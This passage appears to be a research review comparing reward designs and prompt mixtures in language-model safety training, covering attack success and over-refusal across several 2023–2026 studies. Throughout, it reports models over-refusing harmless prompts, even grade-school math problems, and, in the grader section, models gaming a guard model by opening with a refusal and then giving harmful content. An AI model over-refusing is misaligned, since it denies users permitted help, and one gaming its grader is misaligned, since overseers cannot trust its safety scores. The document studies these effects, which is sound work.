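| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |
| Qwen, GPT-4o mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.0% / 19.7% | 19.2% / 15.5% | 17.8% / 25.6% |

Penalizing refusals did not make the models helpful. With the basic reward, Llama's average answer on AlpacaEval fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and the judge usually preferred the starting model's answers. Any answer to a general instruction earned the full reward unless it was a refusal, so a short, thin answer scored as high as a thorough one. Adding the helpfulness term raised the win rate by 19 to 37 points, and Llama's answers became better than the starting model's, though they were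 still shorter.

The helpfulness term did not reliably reduce over-refusal. Refusals of hard borderline prompts rose in both Llama runs. In the Qwen runs, they rose by 22 points with one seed and fell by 50 with the other. Helpfulness scores on AlpacaEval improved by a large margin but did not reflect the extra refusals.

The effect on safety is hard to judge because the seeds differ so much. The two Llama runs with the basic reward used the same prompt mixture but ended with attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3%. With 300 HarmBench test prompts, sampling error would explain a difference of only a few points, so most of the gap must come from training. The result also depends on when the model is tested, since the run that ended at 15.3% was at 1.3% after 200 steps. The helpfulness variant averaged 2.5% on Llama, about 7 points lower than the basic reward's average, but the two basic runs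 differ by more than that. The gain in win rate is much more convincing, because the lowest win rate with the helpfulness term is well above the highest without it.

OpenAI combined safety and helpfulness differently. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that replaced one based on whether the model had correctly refused. The new reward is

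r = h · s

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance with it, and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a lawful alternative. Because the scores are multiplied, a very helpful but dangerous answer earns nothing. To give invented figures, a bare refusal with an h of 0.1 and an s of 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that points the user to something useful might have an h of 0.5 and earn 0.5. A model trained this way has a reason to improve its refusals as well as to avoid unnecessary ones.

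In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained a new model and a refusal-trained model with a setup similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

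This experiment changed more than the reward. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues also changed the answers the model learned to imitate at that stage. The older method taught a model to decide whether to comply or refuse, while the new one taught it to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to allow more general information, and it is unclear from the paper whether the refusal-trained model learned the old policy or the new one. The researchers matched the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data, but they do not state that the safety prompts were identical. The results support the new method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

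Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from better responses to requests that the model still shouldn't fulfill, rather than from less over-refusal. In a larger evaluation of about 9,000 prompts, an automatic grader rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal earning 1. The new model scored more than a point higher on malicious prompts, but only slightly higher on benign prompts and on dual-use ones, where the user's intent is unclear. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

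Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had the new training. Human reviewers rated 85% of o3's answers safe and 90% of GPT-5's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. But GPT-5 also differed in architecture and training data and was more capable in general, so this comparison is very weak evidence about the reward.

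### Changing the form of the score

Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the same grader and the same idea of a good answer but made the reward coarser by converting Jev's probability into a verdict. An answer to a harmful prompt received 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Compared with the probability reward, attack success was 12 points higher for one seed and about 1 point higher for the other, while refusals of hard borderline prompts fell with one seed and rose with the other. The final test results therefore don't show a reliable difference between the two rewards.

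The training records are better evidence that the form of the reward matters. With the binary reward, all eight answers to a harmful prompt received the same score 92% of the time, which left no reward signal. With the probability reward, this happened 70% to 75% of the time. Each step used 32 prompts, about 13 of them harmful, so roughly one harmful prompt per step provided a signal with the binary reward, compared with three or four with the probability reward. The form of the reward therefore changed the effective prompt mixture.

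Lee and colleagues also tracked answers that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe but Jev passed with high confidence. Their share of answers to harmful prompts rose from about 2% to nearly 4% in both binary runs and fell in both runs with the basic probability reward. This suggests that the binary reward pushed the model toward harm that Jev didn't detect. The absolute amounts are uncertain, however, because people who checked a sample of similar cases from two other runs with the probability reward judged only 13% of them harmful.

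*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of reward for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as file systems and payment services. For the pairwise reward, a judge compared two attempts at the same task and picked the better one. The model made four attempts at each task, and each attempt earned 1 point for every win and half a point for every tie. For the pointwise reward, the judge saw one attempt at a time and called it appropriate or inappropriate.

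Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks. In both versions, the judge was told in nearly identical terms that the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, accept benign ones, and lean toward helping in borderline cases. Both rewards therefore discouraged needless refusals.

On AgentHarm, a test of explicitly harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, the refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 74% before training to 87% for the pairwise model and 79% for the pointwise model. On the harmless tasks that the models attempted, the pairwise model scored 0.61 and the pointwise model 0.54. On Agent Security Bench, which inserts malicious instructions into ordinary tasks, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 42% of the time against the pairwise model and 51% against the pointwise model.

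The researchers conclude that pairwise rewards are essential. They argue that a single score cannot distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task at once from one that begins it and stops late. A yes-or-no score also produces many ties among four attempts. When the judge approves all four, only the smaller rewards for correct formatting and short answers can separate them. Pairwise comparisons can still rank tied attempts.

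But the pairwise model completed fewer benign tasks on Agent Security Bench, 84% against 89% for the pointwise model. It also refused more of the direct attacks, 58% against 48%. If we treat every incomplete benign task as a refusal, discrimination (d′) is 1.20 for the pairwise model and 1.18 for the pointwise one. On this test, the pairwise model seems mainly to have become more likely to refuse. The calculation is rough because tasks can also fail for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues also give only one figure per condition, so we don't know how much results vary between runs. The better scores on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, however, suggest some improvement beyond a general increase in refusals.

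In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) changed which part of the output each reward applied to. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that were half harmful and half harmless, with borderline prompts making up a tenth of the harmless half. On harmful prompts, the simplest reward measured only the safety of the final answer. A second version added a reward for exploring harmful ideas during the reasoning and applied the total to the whole output. The final version applied the exploration reward only to the reasoning and the safety reward only to the answer.

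Kim and Kumar justify rewarding harmful reasoning by arguing that a model that works through how a request could be dangerous will be better at recognizing requests that only look dangerous, provided that it returns to a safe answer. All three versions used the same training data, starting model and reward models. On harmless prompts, half of each version's reward was for general answer quality and half was for not refusing.

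The three versions scored 0.892, 0.910 and 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and compliance with borderline requests. The improvement is small, and the measure is a poor guide to the trade-off. It is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so two models with the same average rate can score differently, and the one with the larger gap between its rates scores higher. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both. Even a model that refused everything would score 0.71. The final version also normalized rewards separately for the reasoning and the answer and skipped some uninformative outputs, so it changed the update rule as well as the reward.

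Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each version because results varied between runs and checkpoints. This makes the comparison fairer, but one score per averaged model doesn't show how much the runs differed. They also forced the models to begin with harmful reasoning written by another model. On one set of harmful prompts, the answers' safety score was 0.869 with the simplest reward and 0.901 with the final version. This supports the idea that the model had learned to recover from harmful reasoning, but the test didn't measure over-refusal.

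A reward for one type of prompt can affect behavior on another. In an earlier attempt in the same study, the reward for harmful reasoning applied to the whole output, and the reasoning became more harmful than the researchers wanted. The reasoning on harmless prompts also became more harmful, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful, even though the reward for harmless prompts had not changed.

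### Changing the grader

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training on human preferences with training on preferences from a language model. Human evaluators rated 64% of answers harmless before this training, 76% after training with human labels and 88% after training with AI labels. The 12-point advantage for AI labels is substantial, but the harmlessness rate doesn't measure over-refusal, and a model could raise it by refusing more.

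On Llama, Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard for detecting both harm and refusals, but kept the prompts and the probability form of the reward. With WildGuard, attack success on HarmBench was the same for one seed and 9 points lower for the other. On StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, the WildGuard models did worse than the starting model, while the Jev models did better than it. Many of the harmful answers that WildGuard failed to flag during training opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, so the model got credit for refusing.

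Another pair of conditions kept the score binary and compared Jev with GPT-4o mini as the grader for harmful prompts. The Llama models trained with GPT-4o mini had attack success rates 9 to 10 points lower, but refused 8 to 21 points more of the hard borderline prompts. Because there were only two seeds, this is tentative evidence that the choice of grader moved the model along the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering borderline prompts. Training with GPT-4o mini did not improve quality or safety in general, since AlpacaEval win rates were nearly the same for both graders and StrongREJECT scores were slightly better with Jev.

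The strongest sign that the grader affects over-refusal comes from using GPT-4o mini only for answers that Jev could not confidently classify as harmful or harmless. Compared with using Jev alone, this raised Llama's refusals of hard borderline prompts by about 24 points with both seeds, without a clear gain in safety. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless answers in Jev's uncertain range. Penalizing harmless answers to difficult prompts can train a model to refuse those prompts. The effect did not repeat on Qwen, where refusals rose sharply with one seed and fell sharply with the other.

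### Does penalizing refusals matter more than the grader?

In these experiments, whether the reward discourages needless refusals seems to matter more than who or what grades the answers. The Qwen team used the same guard model in both of its rewards, and only the reward with no incentive to answer produced near-total refusal. Lee and colleagues penalized refusals on harmless prompts in every condition, and changing the grader never had such an extreme effect. Their Llama models refused fewer than 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts under every reward.

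Their results on harder prompts fit less well with the idea that the refusal penalty is decisive. Qwen2.5 refused 17.9% of the hard borderline prompts before training, and 47.8% and 76.9% after training with a reward that explicitly penalized refusing such prompts. Llama's over-refusal also rose when GPT-4o mini took over the uncertain cases, though the penalty stayed the same. Differences between seeds were sometimes larger still. With WildGuard as the grader, one Llama model refused 59.1% of hard borderline prompts and the other 19.6%.

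The safe-completions comparison doesn't test the idea directly, because OpenAI's older reward already depended on whether a refusal was correct, so a needless refusal should have scored badly under both rewards. The new reward added an incentive to make justified refusals more useful, and most of the measured gain in helpfulness appeared in those refusals. In the studies of pairwise and competing rewards, every version of the reward also discouraged needless refusals. The differences between versions were modest, as the idea would predict, but these studies changed the form of the reward and not the grader.

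None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train models with and without a refusal penalty under two different graders, using several seeds for each combination. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that adding a refusal penalty to a reward that otherwise measures only harm can keep a model from learning to refuse almost everything. On hard borderline prompts, grader mistakes and variation between runs can still change refusal rates by tens of percentage points.

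The balance of the prompts may partly explain why the penalty alone did not reduce over-refusal. Lee and colleagues' pool contained four harmful prompts for every three borderline ones. In the toy case, where the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, that ratio raises refusals even with the two-sided scorer. More borderline prompts might have reduced over-refusal, but the researchers kept the same proportions in every run.

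## Experiments that change the prompts and keep the training signal

A mixture sweep can change the amount of safety data, the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, or how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. These often change together. For example, adding harmful prompts to a fixed set of ordinary instructions increases both the amount of safety data and the harmful share of the mixture.

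Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which limits the comparison with reward swaps. In that setup, harmless prompts normally come with helpful answers, and training on those answers always pushes the model away from refusal. The results are therefore a better guide to rewards that also discourage needless refusals than to rewards that measure only harm. Mu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues ran sweeps with reinforcement learning, but their studies also varied the reward.

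### Adding safety data

Early studies looked at how much safety data a model needs. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA 7B and two similar models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. For the safety examples, they took questions people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals.

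Without safety data in the training mixture, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the answers much less harmful, as measured by a scoring model the researchers trained and by OpenAI's moderation tool. With 2,000 examples, or 9% of the mixture, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

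This side effect did not show up on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality. The win rate against an older OpenAI model was 30% with no safety data and 33% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model became too cautious because the mixture had too few prompts like those in XSTest.

Meta ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes six models, each trained on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and a different share (0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%) of about 100,000 safety samples. The paper places this experiment in the reinforcement learning stage, but the procedure it describes is supervised fine-tuning from the pretrained model. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Both scores came from Meta's own reward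 models.

False refusals also became more common. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". In another example, a user asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The model wrote them with up to 10% of the safety data, called the request inappropriate and offered gentler jokes with 25%, and refused to write any with 50%. Between 10% and 25%, the answer's safety score jumped from 0.18 to 0.91, while its helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.48. The safety reward model therefore gave a much higher score to an answer that most users would probably have found worse.

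The largest safety sets in the two studies made up similar shares of the training data, 9% and 10%. But both teams kept the number of ordinary instructions fixed, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the amount of safety data from that of its share. To separate them, a researcher would have to train one model on, say, 1,000 safety examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, and another on twice as many of each.

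*Llama 2* also compares two reinforcement learning checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. The model trained with them gave fewer answers with very low safety scores, and its helpfulness scores did not drop. But the paper reports only reward model scores for this comparison, not refusal rates. Meta's safety stage also introduced a separate safety reward model, so the prompts may not have been the only difference.

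### Balancing attacks with harmless look-alikes

Later researchers paid more attention to which harmless prompts go into the mixture. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested harmless requests from WildJailbreak that were disguised as attacks. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both of which had already been through safety training.

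To find useful attacks, they had each model answer each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times and used three guard models to judge the answers. They kept the prompts that produced harmful answers on some attempts but not all, which left 2,388 for the larger model. The target answer for each prompt was one of the model's own safe answers.

The researchers then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts, those that had most often produced harmful answers, or a random half. In the mixed versions, they alternated the same attacks with an equal number of disguised harmless prompts, again using the model's own answers as targets. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first two columns use WildJailbreak's test prompts, and the third uses plain harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix. The last column is an estimate of discrimination,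 calculated from the first two by counting every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal.

| Training prompts | Attack success | Refusals, disguised harmless | Refusals, plain harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| Plain harmless only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
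| Hardest attacks and disguised harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Random attacks and disguised harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse most prompts that looked like attacks, whatever they asked for. Adding harmless prompts disguised as attacks cut refusals on two test sets of such prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest attacks and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones, but stayed below the starting model's 11.5%.

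This is a large effect, but training did not make the model better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. Training on attacks alone cut its d′ by about half, and adding the disguised harmless prompts restored it at most to its starting value. On the 3-billion-parameter model, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.0 and recovered only to 1.4. By this rough measure, the best mixture increased safety and reduced compliance without damaging discrimination, but it did not improve the trade-off between safety and compliance.

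Choosing harder attacks involved a similar trade-off. In the mixed versions, training on the hardest half of the attacks instead of a random half lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points on the larger model and 3.4 on the smaller one. But it also raised refusals of disguised harmless prompts by 11 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learned finer distinctions from the easier attacks in the random half.

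The researchers added harmless prompts without removing any attacks, so the mixed versions had twice as much training data. When a model was trained only on plain harmless prompts, its refusals of disguised ones rose by 10 points, which shows that additional training does not lower these refusals by itself. But no version mixed attacks with plain harmless prompts, so the study can't show whether the harmless prompts needed to resemble attacks. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so the larger differences are more trustworthy than the gaps of about 3 points between hard and random attacks.

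### How close the harmless prompts need to be

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested resemblance more directly. They argue that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with its harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the ordinary task of making a video, and either could later trigger a refusal.

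To counter this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely. They compared the resulting 248 matched harmless samples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca samples, using the same harmful data in both cases.

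The researchers ran the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning under a rule-based reward. The table gives the results for a version of Llama 3 modified to remove its refusals. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Training and harmless data | SorryBench attack success | JailbreakBench attack success | Refusals, JailbreakBench harmless | Refusals, hard OR-Bench | Refusals, GSM8K |
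|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.7% | 80% | 10% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 1.4% | 0% | 96% | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Supervised, matched | 8.0% | 3% | 56% | 59.2% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement, Alpaca | 8.2% | 0% | 67% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, matched | 25.3% | 5% | 18% | 57.1% | 0% |

With both training methods, the 248 matched samples led to far fewer false refusals than almost 90 times as many generic samples, but also to more harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, attack success on SorryBench tripled, from 8% with Alpaca to 25% with matched data. The tradeoff was still favorable, because the model trained with Alpaca refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. It refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and 92% of SorryBench's harmful ones, while the model trained with matched data refused 57% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the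 harmful ones.

The supervised comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of generic data. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers should not refuse 96% of grade-school math problems. Bianchi and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety examples into a similar amount of Alpaca data, and their model still answered ordinary instructions. One possible reason for the difference is that Xue and colleagues weighted the harmful and harmless data separately in the training loss, so the number of Alpaca samples may not reflect their influence on the model. A second model, based on Qwen2.5, refused 30% of the math problems after supervised training with Alpaca and none with matched data.

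The reinforcement learning results are more plausible, because the Alpaca model answered every math problem and refused mainly the prompts that resembled harmful ones. They also come closest here to testing prompts under a fixed reward. But Xue and colleagues describe that reward only as a check on whether an answer is harmful. If it did not penalize needless refusals, the harmless prompts could have affected training only through the drift penalty, which would discourage new refusals mainly on prompts similar to those in the mixture. This would explain why matched prompts did better than generic ones.

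The study measures both rates by searching replies for stock refusal phrases. A reply that avoids the harmful request without using such a phrase therefore counts as a successful attack, and a vague, useless reply to a harmless prompt counts as compliance. The method reduced the damage from safety training but did not remove it. After supervised training with matched data, refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 17% to 59%, which contradicts Xue and colleagues' claim that their method reduced refusals below the starting level.

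Another supervised fine-tuning experiment used matched prompts that were progressively less similar to the harmful ones. The second level of rewriting could drop one element of the request, such as the word "legally", and the third could drop several.

| Harmless training data | SorryBench attack success | Refusals of ordinary Koala prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| Second level of rewriting | 3.5% | 54.6% |
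| Third level of rewriting | 4.2% | 60.3% |
| Alpaca | 1.4% | 57.2% |

This is the most direct test of resemblance, because it changes the wording of the harmless prompts without switching to a much larger dataset. A fairly small change in wording raised refusals by 33 points and lowered attack success by 4 or 5. Combining the two tests gives a d′ of about 2.2 with the matched prompts, and 1.7 and 1.5 with the rewritten ones. Reducing the resemblance therefore seems to have made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as more likely to refuse.

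The Alpaca model has a d′ of about 2.0 on the same pair of tests, not much lower than the matched model's. On ordinary prompts, much of the difference between the two models was in how readily they refused. Matched data had a much clearer advantage on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The sensitivity to small changes in wording is surprising enough that it needs confirming with repeated training runs, which the paper doesn't report.

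Other evidence also suggests that refusals spread to similar prompts. After supervised training on harmful requests alone, the Llama 3 model refused all the sanitized requests and 96% of their most distant rewrites. When harmless data had most of the weight in training, it refused 71% of the sanitized requests and 45% of those rewrites. In Llama 2's internal representations, the ordinary prompts it refused were closer to the sanitized training requests than the ones it answered were. This is a correlation, but it fits the theoretical prediction that harmless data should matter most where the model confuses harmless and harmful prompts.

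### Pairs on the same topic

A developer may want a model to refuse only some requests on a topic. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, studied political persuasion, where the model was supposed to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but answer factual questions about the same events. They used a form of supervised fine-tuning in which Qwen3-8B learned to imitate, on harmful prompts, refusals it had written when instructed to refuse. On harmless prompts, a penalty kept its word probabilities close to the original model's.

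Training only on about 40,000 harmful political prompts raised refusals of such prompts from 9% to 85%. The model also refused more prompts unrelated to political persuasion. Its unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

The researchers then added harmless prompts, each taken from a pair with a harmful prompt on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks for text condemning the force's enforcement of the policy as malicious. Adding 4,986 of these harmless prompts to a mixture with about 32,000 harmful prompts reduced refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 33% to 4%. Refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs fell only from 92% to 88%.

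These figures give a d′ of about 1.8 without the paired prompts and 2.9 with them. This gain in discrimination is much larger than the one from disguised harmless prompts in Gupta and colleagues' study, although the two studies use very different tests. The gain is also unlikely to be noise, because when López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their recipes with another random seed, refusal rates on harmless prompts never differed by more than 6.5 points between runs of the same recipe.

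But the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In a comparison after 12 passes through the data, adding paired prompts reduced Qwen's refusals on the harmless side from 53% to 5%, but its XSTest refusals stayed at 13% and its rate of unsafe answers on the general safety tests barely changed. The same addition reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's harmless-side refusals from 82% to 29% and left its XSTest refusals at about 18%. A developer who trained on political pairs and tested only on XSTest would miss the improvement.

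The test may also make the pairs look more effective than they are. The same generator produced the new pairs, although it built them from an earlier set of political prompts. In the paper's examples, the harmless prompts are questions that begin with "What", while the harmful ones are commands such as "Write a compelling argument". A model could separate many of these pairs by their grammar without learning much about manipulation. Testing it on factual requests phrased as commands and manipulative requests phrased as questions would help to rule this out.

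The researchers used a different set of 11,955 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. The set covered 18 types of prompt, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violent verbs aimed at harmless targets. Adding these prompts to the harmful data sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues had suspected that their own mixture lacked such prompts.

Some of the improvement probably came from the training prompts resembling the test. Of the new training prompts, 62% fall into three categories that are also in XSTest: words with two meanings, figures of speech and safe targets. The effect on safety is less clear, because the prompts reduced unsafe answers according to the paper's text but increased them according to the caption of the relevant figure. The model trained only on harmful prompts already gave almost no unsafe answers, so there was very little room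 for a reduction.

Dangerous-looking prompts and paired prompts also corrected different mistakes. When the mixture already contained pairs, adding dangerous-looking prompts further reduced refusals on XSTest. A developer therefore needs to know which harmless requests a model refuses before choosing which prompts to add.

### Carrying over to other requests

Refusal can spread well beyond the topics in the training data, as the political experiment shows, but changing the form of a request can weaken it. Bianchi and colleagues compared safety training on questions, such as how to break into a house, with training on the same requests phrased as instructions and on an equal mix of both forms. The models trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions or the mix.

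The researchers found a related gap between how models responded to questions and to instructions. Even without safety training, a model would usually disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would still write an argument for the claim when told to. A developer who tested such a model only with questions could easily overestimate its safety.

How researchers produce target answers can also leave gaps in the mixture. When López-Ávila and colleagues gave their model one attempt to write a refusal to each political prompt, it failed on 8,009 of them, or 20%. Dropping these prompts would remove the requests that were hardest for the model to refuse, even if the original collection had covered them well. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. The researchers do not claim that the more complete dataset produced a better final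 model, so the benefit of keeping these prompts is uncertain.

Prompt length may also matter. A model trained on political prompts of controlled lengths refused more harmful requests in every length range than one trained on the harmful halves of the pairs, which tended to be longer. The difference was greatest for requests of two to eight words. The researchers also generated the two training sets differently, so length may not be the whole explanation.

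None of these studies tested models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Moving from chat to such tasks is a much bigger change than rephrasing a question as an instruction, because an agent can do harm through a sequence of actions that each look ordinary. The experiments give no reason to assume that training on a mixture of chat requests alone would teach an agent when to stop.

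### Keeping the prompts and changing the answers

López-Ávila and colleagues also ran a comparison that resembles a reward swap. To reduce over-refusal, they added about 5,000 general harmless prompts with answers from SafeChain, an external dataset. They then replaced those answers with the model's own, after using a guard model to check that none was a refusal. The prompts in the two versions were almost identical, with 4,953 in common.

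Although the study was mainly about choosing prompts, changing the answers while keeping the prompts substantially reduced over-refusal. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of harmful training data and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Both drops are larger than the differences between random seeds, which were up to 8 points. Unsafe answers also increased modestly.

One likely explanation is the penalty used on harmless prompts, which compares the trained and original models' word probabilities along the supplied answer. The penalty protects the replies Qwen would normally give if Qwen wrote that answer, but if another model wrote it, the penalty protects behavior on text that Qwen might never write. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers also added the guard model's check when they changed the source of the answers.

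The general harmless data also undid most of the broader safety gain. After 12 passes, a model trained with the self-written answers gave unsafe responses 21% of the time on the general safety tests, compared with 26% before any training, and refused 3% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Its d′ on these tests was about 2.7, the same as the original model's. A model trained on a similar set of harmful political prompts, without harmless data, gave unsafe responses only 0.2% of the time but refused 70% of the XSTest prompts. The model with the self-written answers still refused 76% of harmful requests on political persuasion, up from 9% before training. This would be close to the intended result for a developer who wanted to change the model's behavior only on that topic.

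## Experiments that vary both in one training setup

When one study changes the reward source and another changes the prompt mixture, it is hard to tell which change had the larger effect, because the studies usually also differ in model, test and grader. Three studies changed both while keeping most of the setup the same: Mu and colleagues' work on OpenAI's rule-based rewards, Kim and colleagues' work with a small reasoning model, and Ivison and colleagues' broad study of training on preferences. None of the three teams set out to compare how much the two choices affect refusals, so the comparison here relies on runs they did for other purposes.

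### From yes-or-no statements to a reward

The policy that Mu and colleagues wrote sorts prompts into three types: those the model should comply with, those it should firmly refuse, and messages from users who want to harm themselves, which call for a gentler refusal that acknowledges their feelings. Each type has its own ranking of answers. When the model should refuse firmly, the best answer is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. When the model should comply, any refusal ranks below a helpful answer.

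To apply these rankings, the method restricts the grading model to replying "yes" or "no" to each statement about an answer and uses the probability of "yes" as a feature φ_i. It also multiplies some of these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and uses these estimates as features too. There are 20 features for firm refusals, 23 for gentle refusals and 18 for compliant answers. The prompt's label determines which set applies, so the method includes a form of reward routing.

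The weights come from comparisons between answers of known quality. For each training prompt, a model wrote four answers to order. On a harmful prompt, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. The researchers then chose the weights that minimized

L(w) = (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

where the sum covers N pairs in which answer a should outrank answer b. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the helpfulness reward model gives a harmful answer 2 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules must then favor the refusal by at least 2.5 to bring the loss to zero. If the reward model already preferred the refusal by 3, the rules would not need to add anything. The fitted weights therefore depend on the reward model to which the rules are an addition, and they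 tend to correct whatever mistakes that model makes. Because there are so few weights, about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The researchers trained the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. PPO compares an answer's score with a predicted score, while GRPO compares it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The size of a reward therefore affects training more under PPO.

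### Changing the reward on the same prompts

The best-controlled swaps in the study used a medium-sized model, which took about 0.5% as much computation to train as the largest one. The table shows two versions of this model after supervised fine-tuning and four models after reinforcement learning on the same safety prompts. The "human" reward comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons and annotators' ratings of safety answers. The last column estimates discrimination by treating the safety rate as the share of harmful prompts refused.

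| Safety answers in fine-tuning | Reward | Safety | Compliance | Ideal refusal style | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None yet | 90.9% | 88.7% | 53.9% | 2.5 |
| Human | Human | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 3.1 |
| Human | Human and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 3.2 |
| Machine-written | None yet | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 2.5 |
| Machine-written | Helpfulness | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| Machine-written | Helpfulness and rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 3.1 |

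Mu and colleagues list these rates in an appendix table, but judging by the results in the main text, its safety and compliance headings are swapped for these models.

Adding the rules to the human reward raised compliance by 16 points and lowered safety by 3. Adding them to the helpfulness reward raised safety by 5 points and lowered compliance by 2. The two models in each pair had the same prompts and fine-tuning data, so the reward is the only intended difference.

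The rules had opposite effects because the two underlying rewards had opposite faults. Without the rules, the human reward and the helpfulness reward produced models 10 points apart on safety and 20 points apart on compliance. Adding the rules shrank both gaps to about 2 points. At least on these two rates, a developer would therefore need to choose the underlying reward model carefully only when training without the rules.

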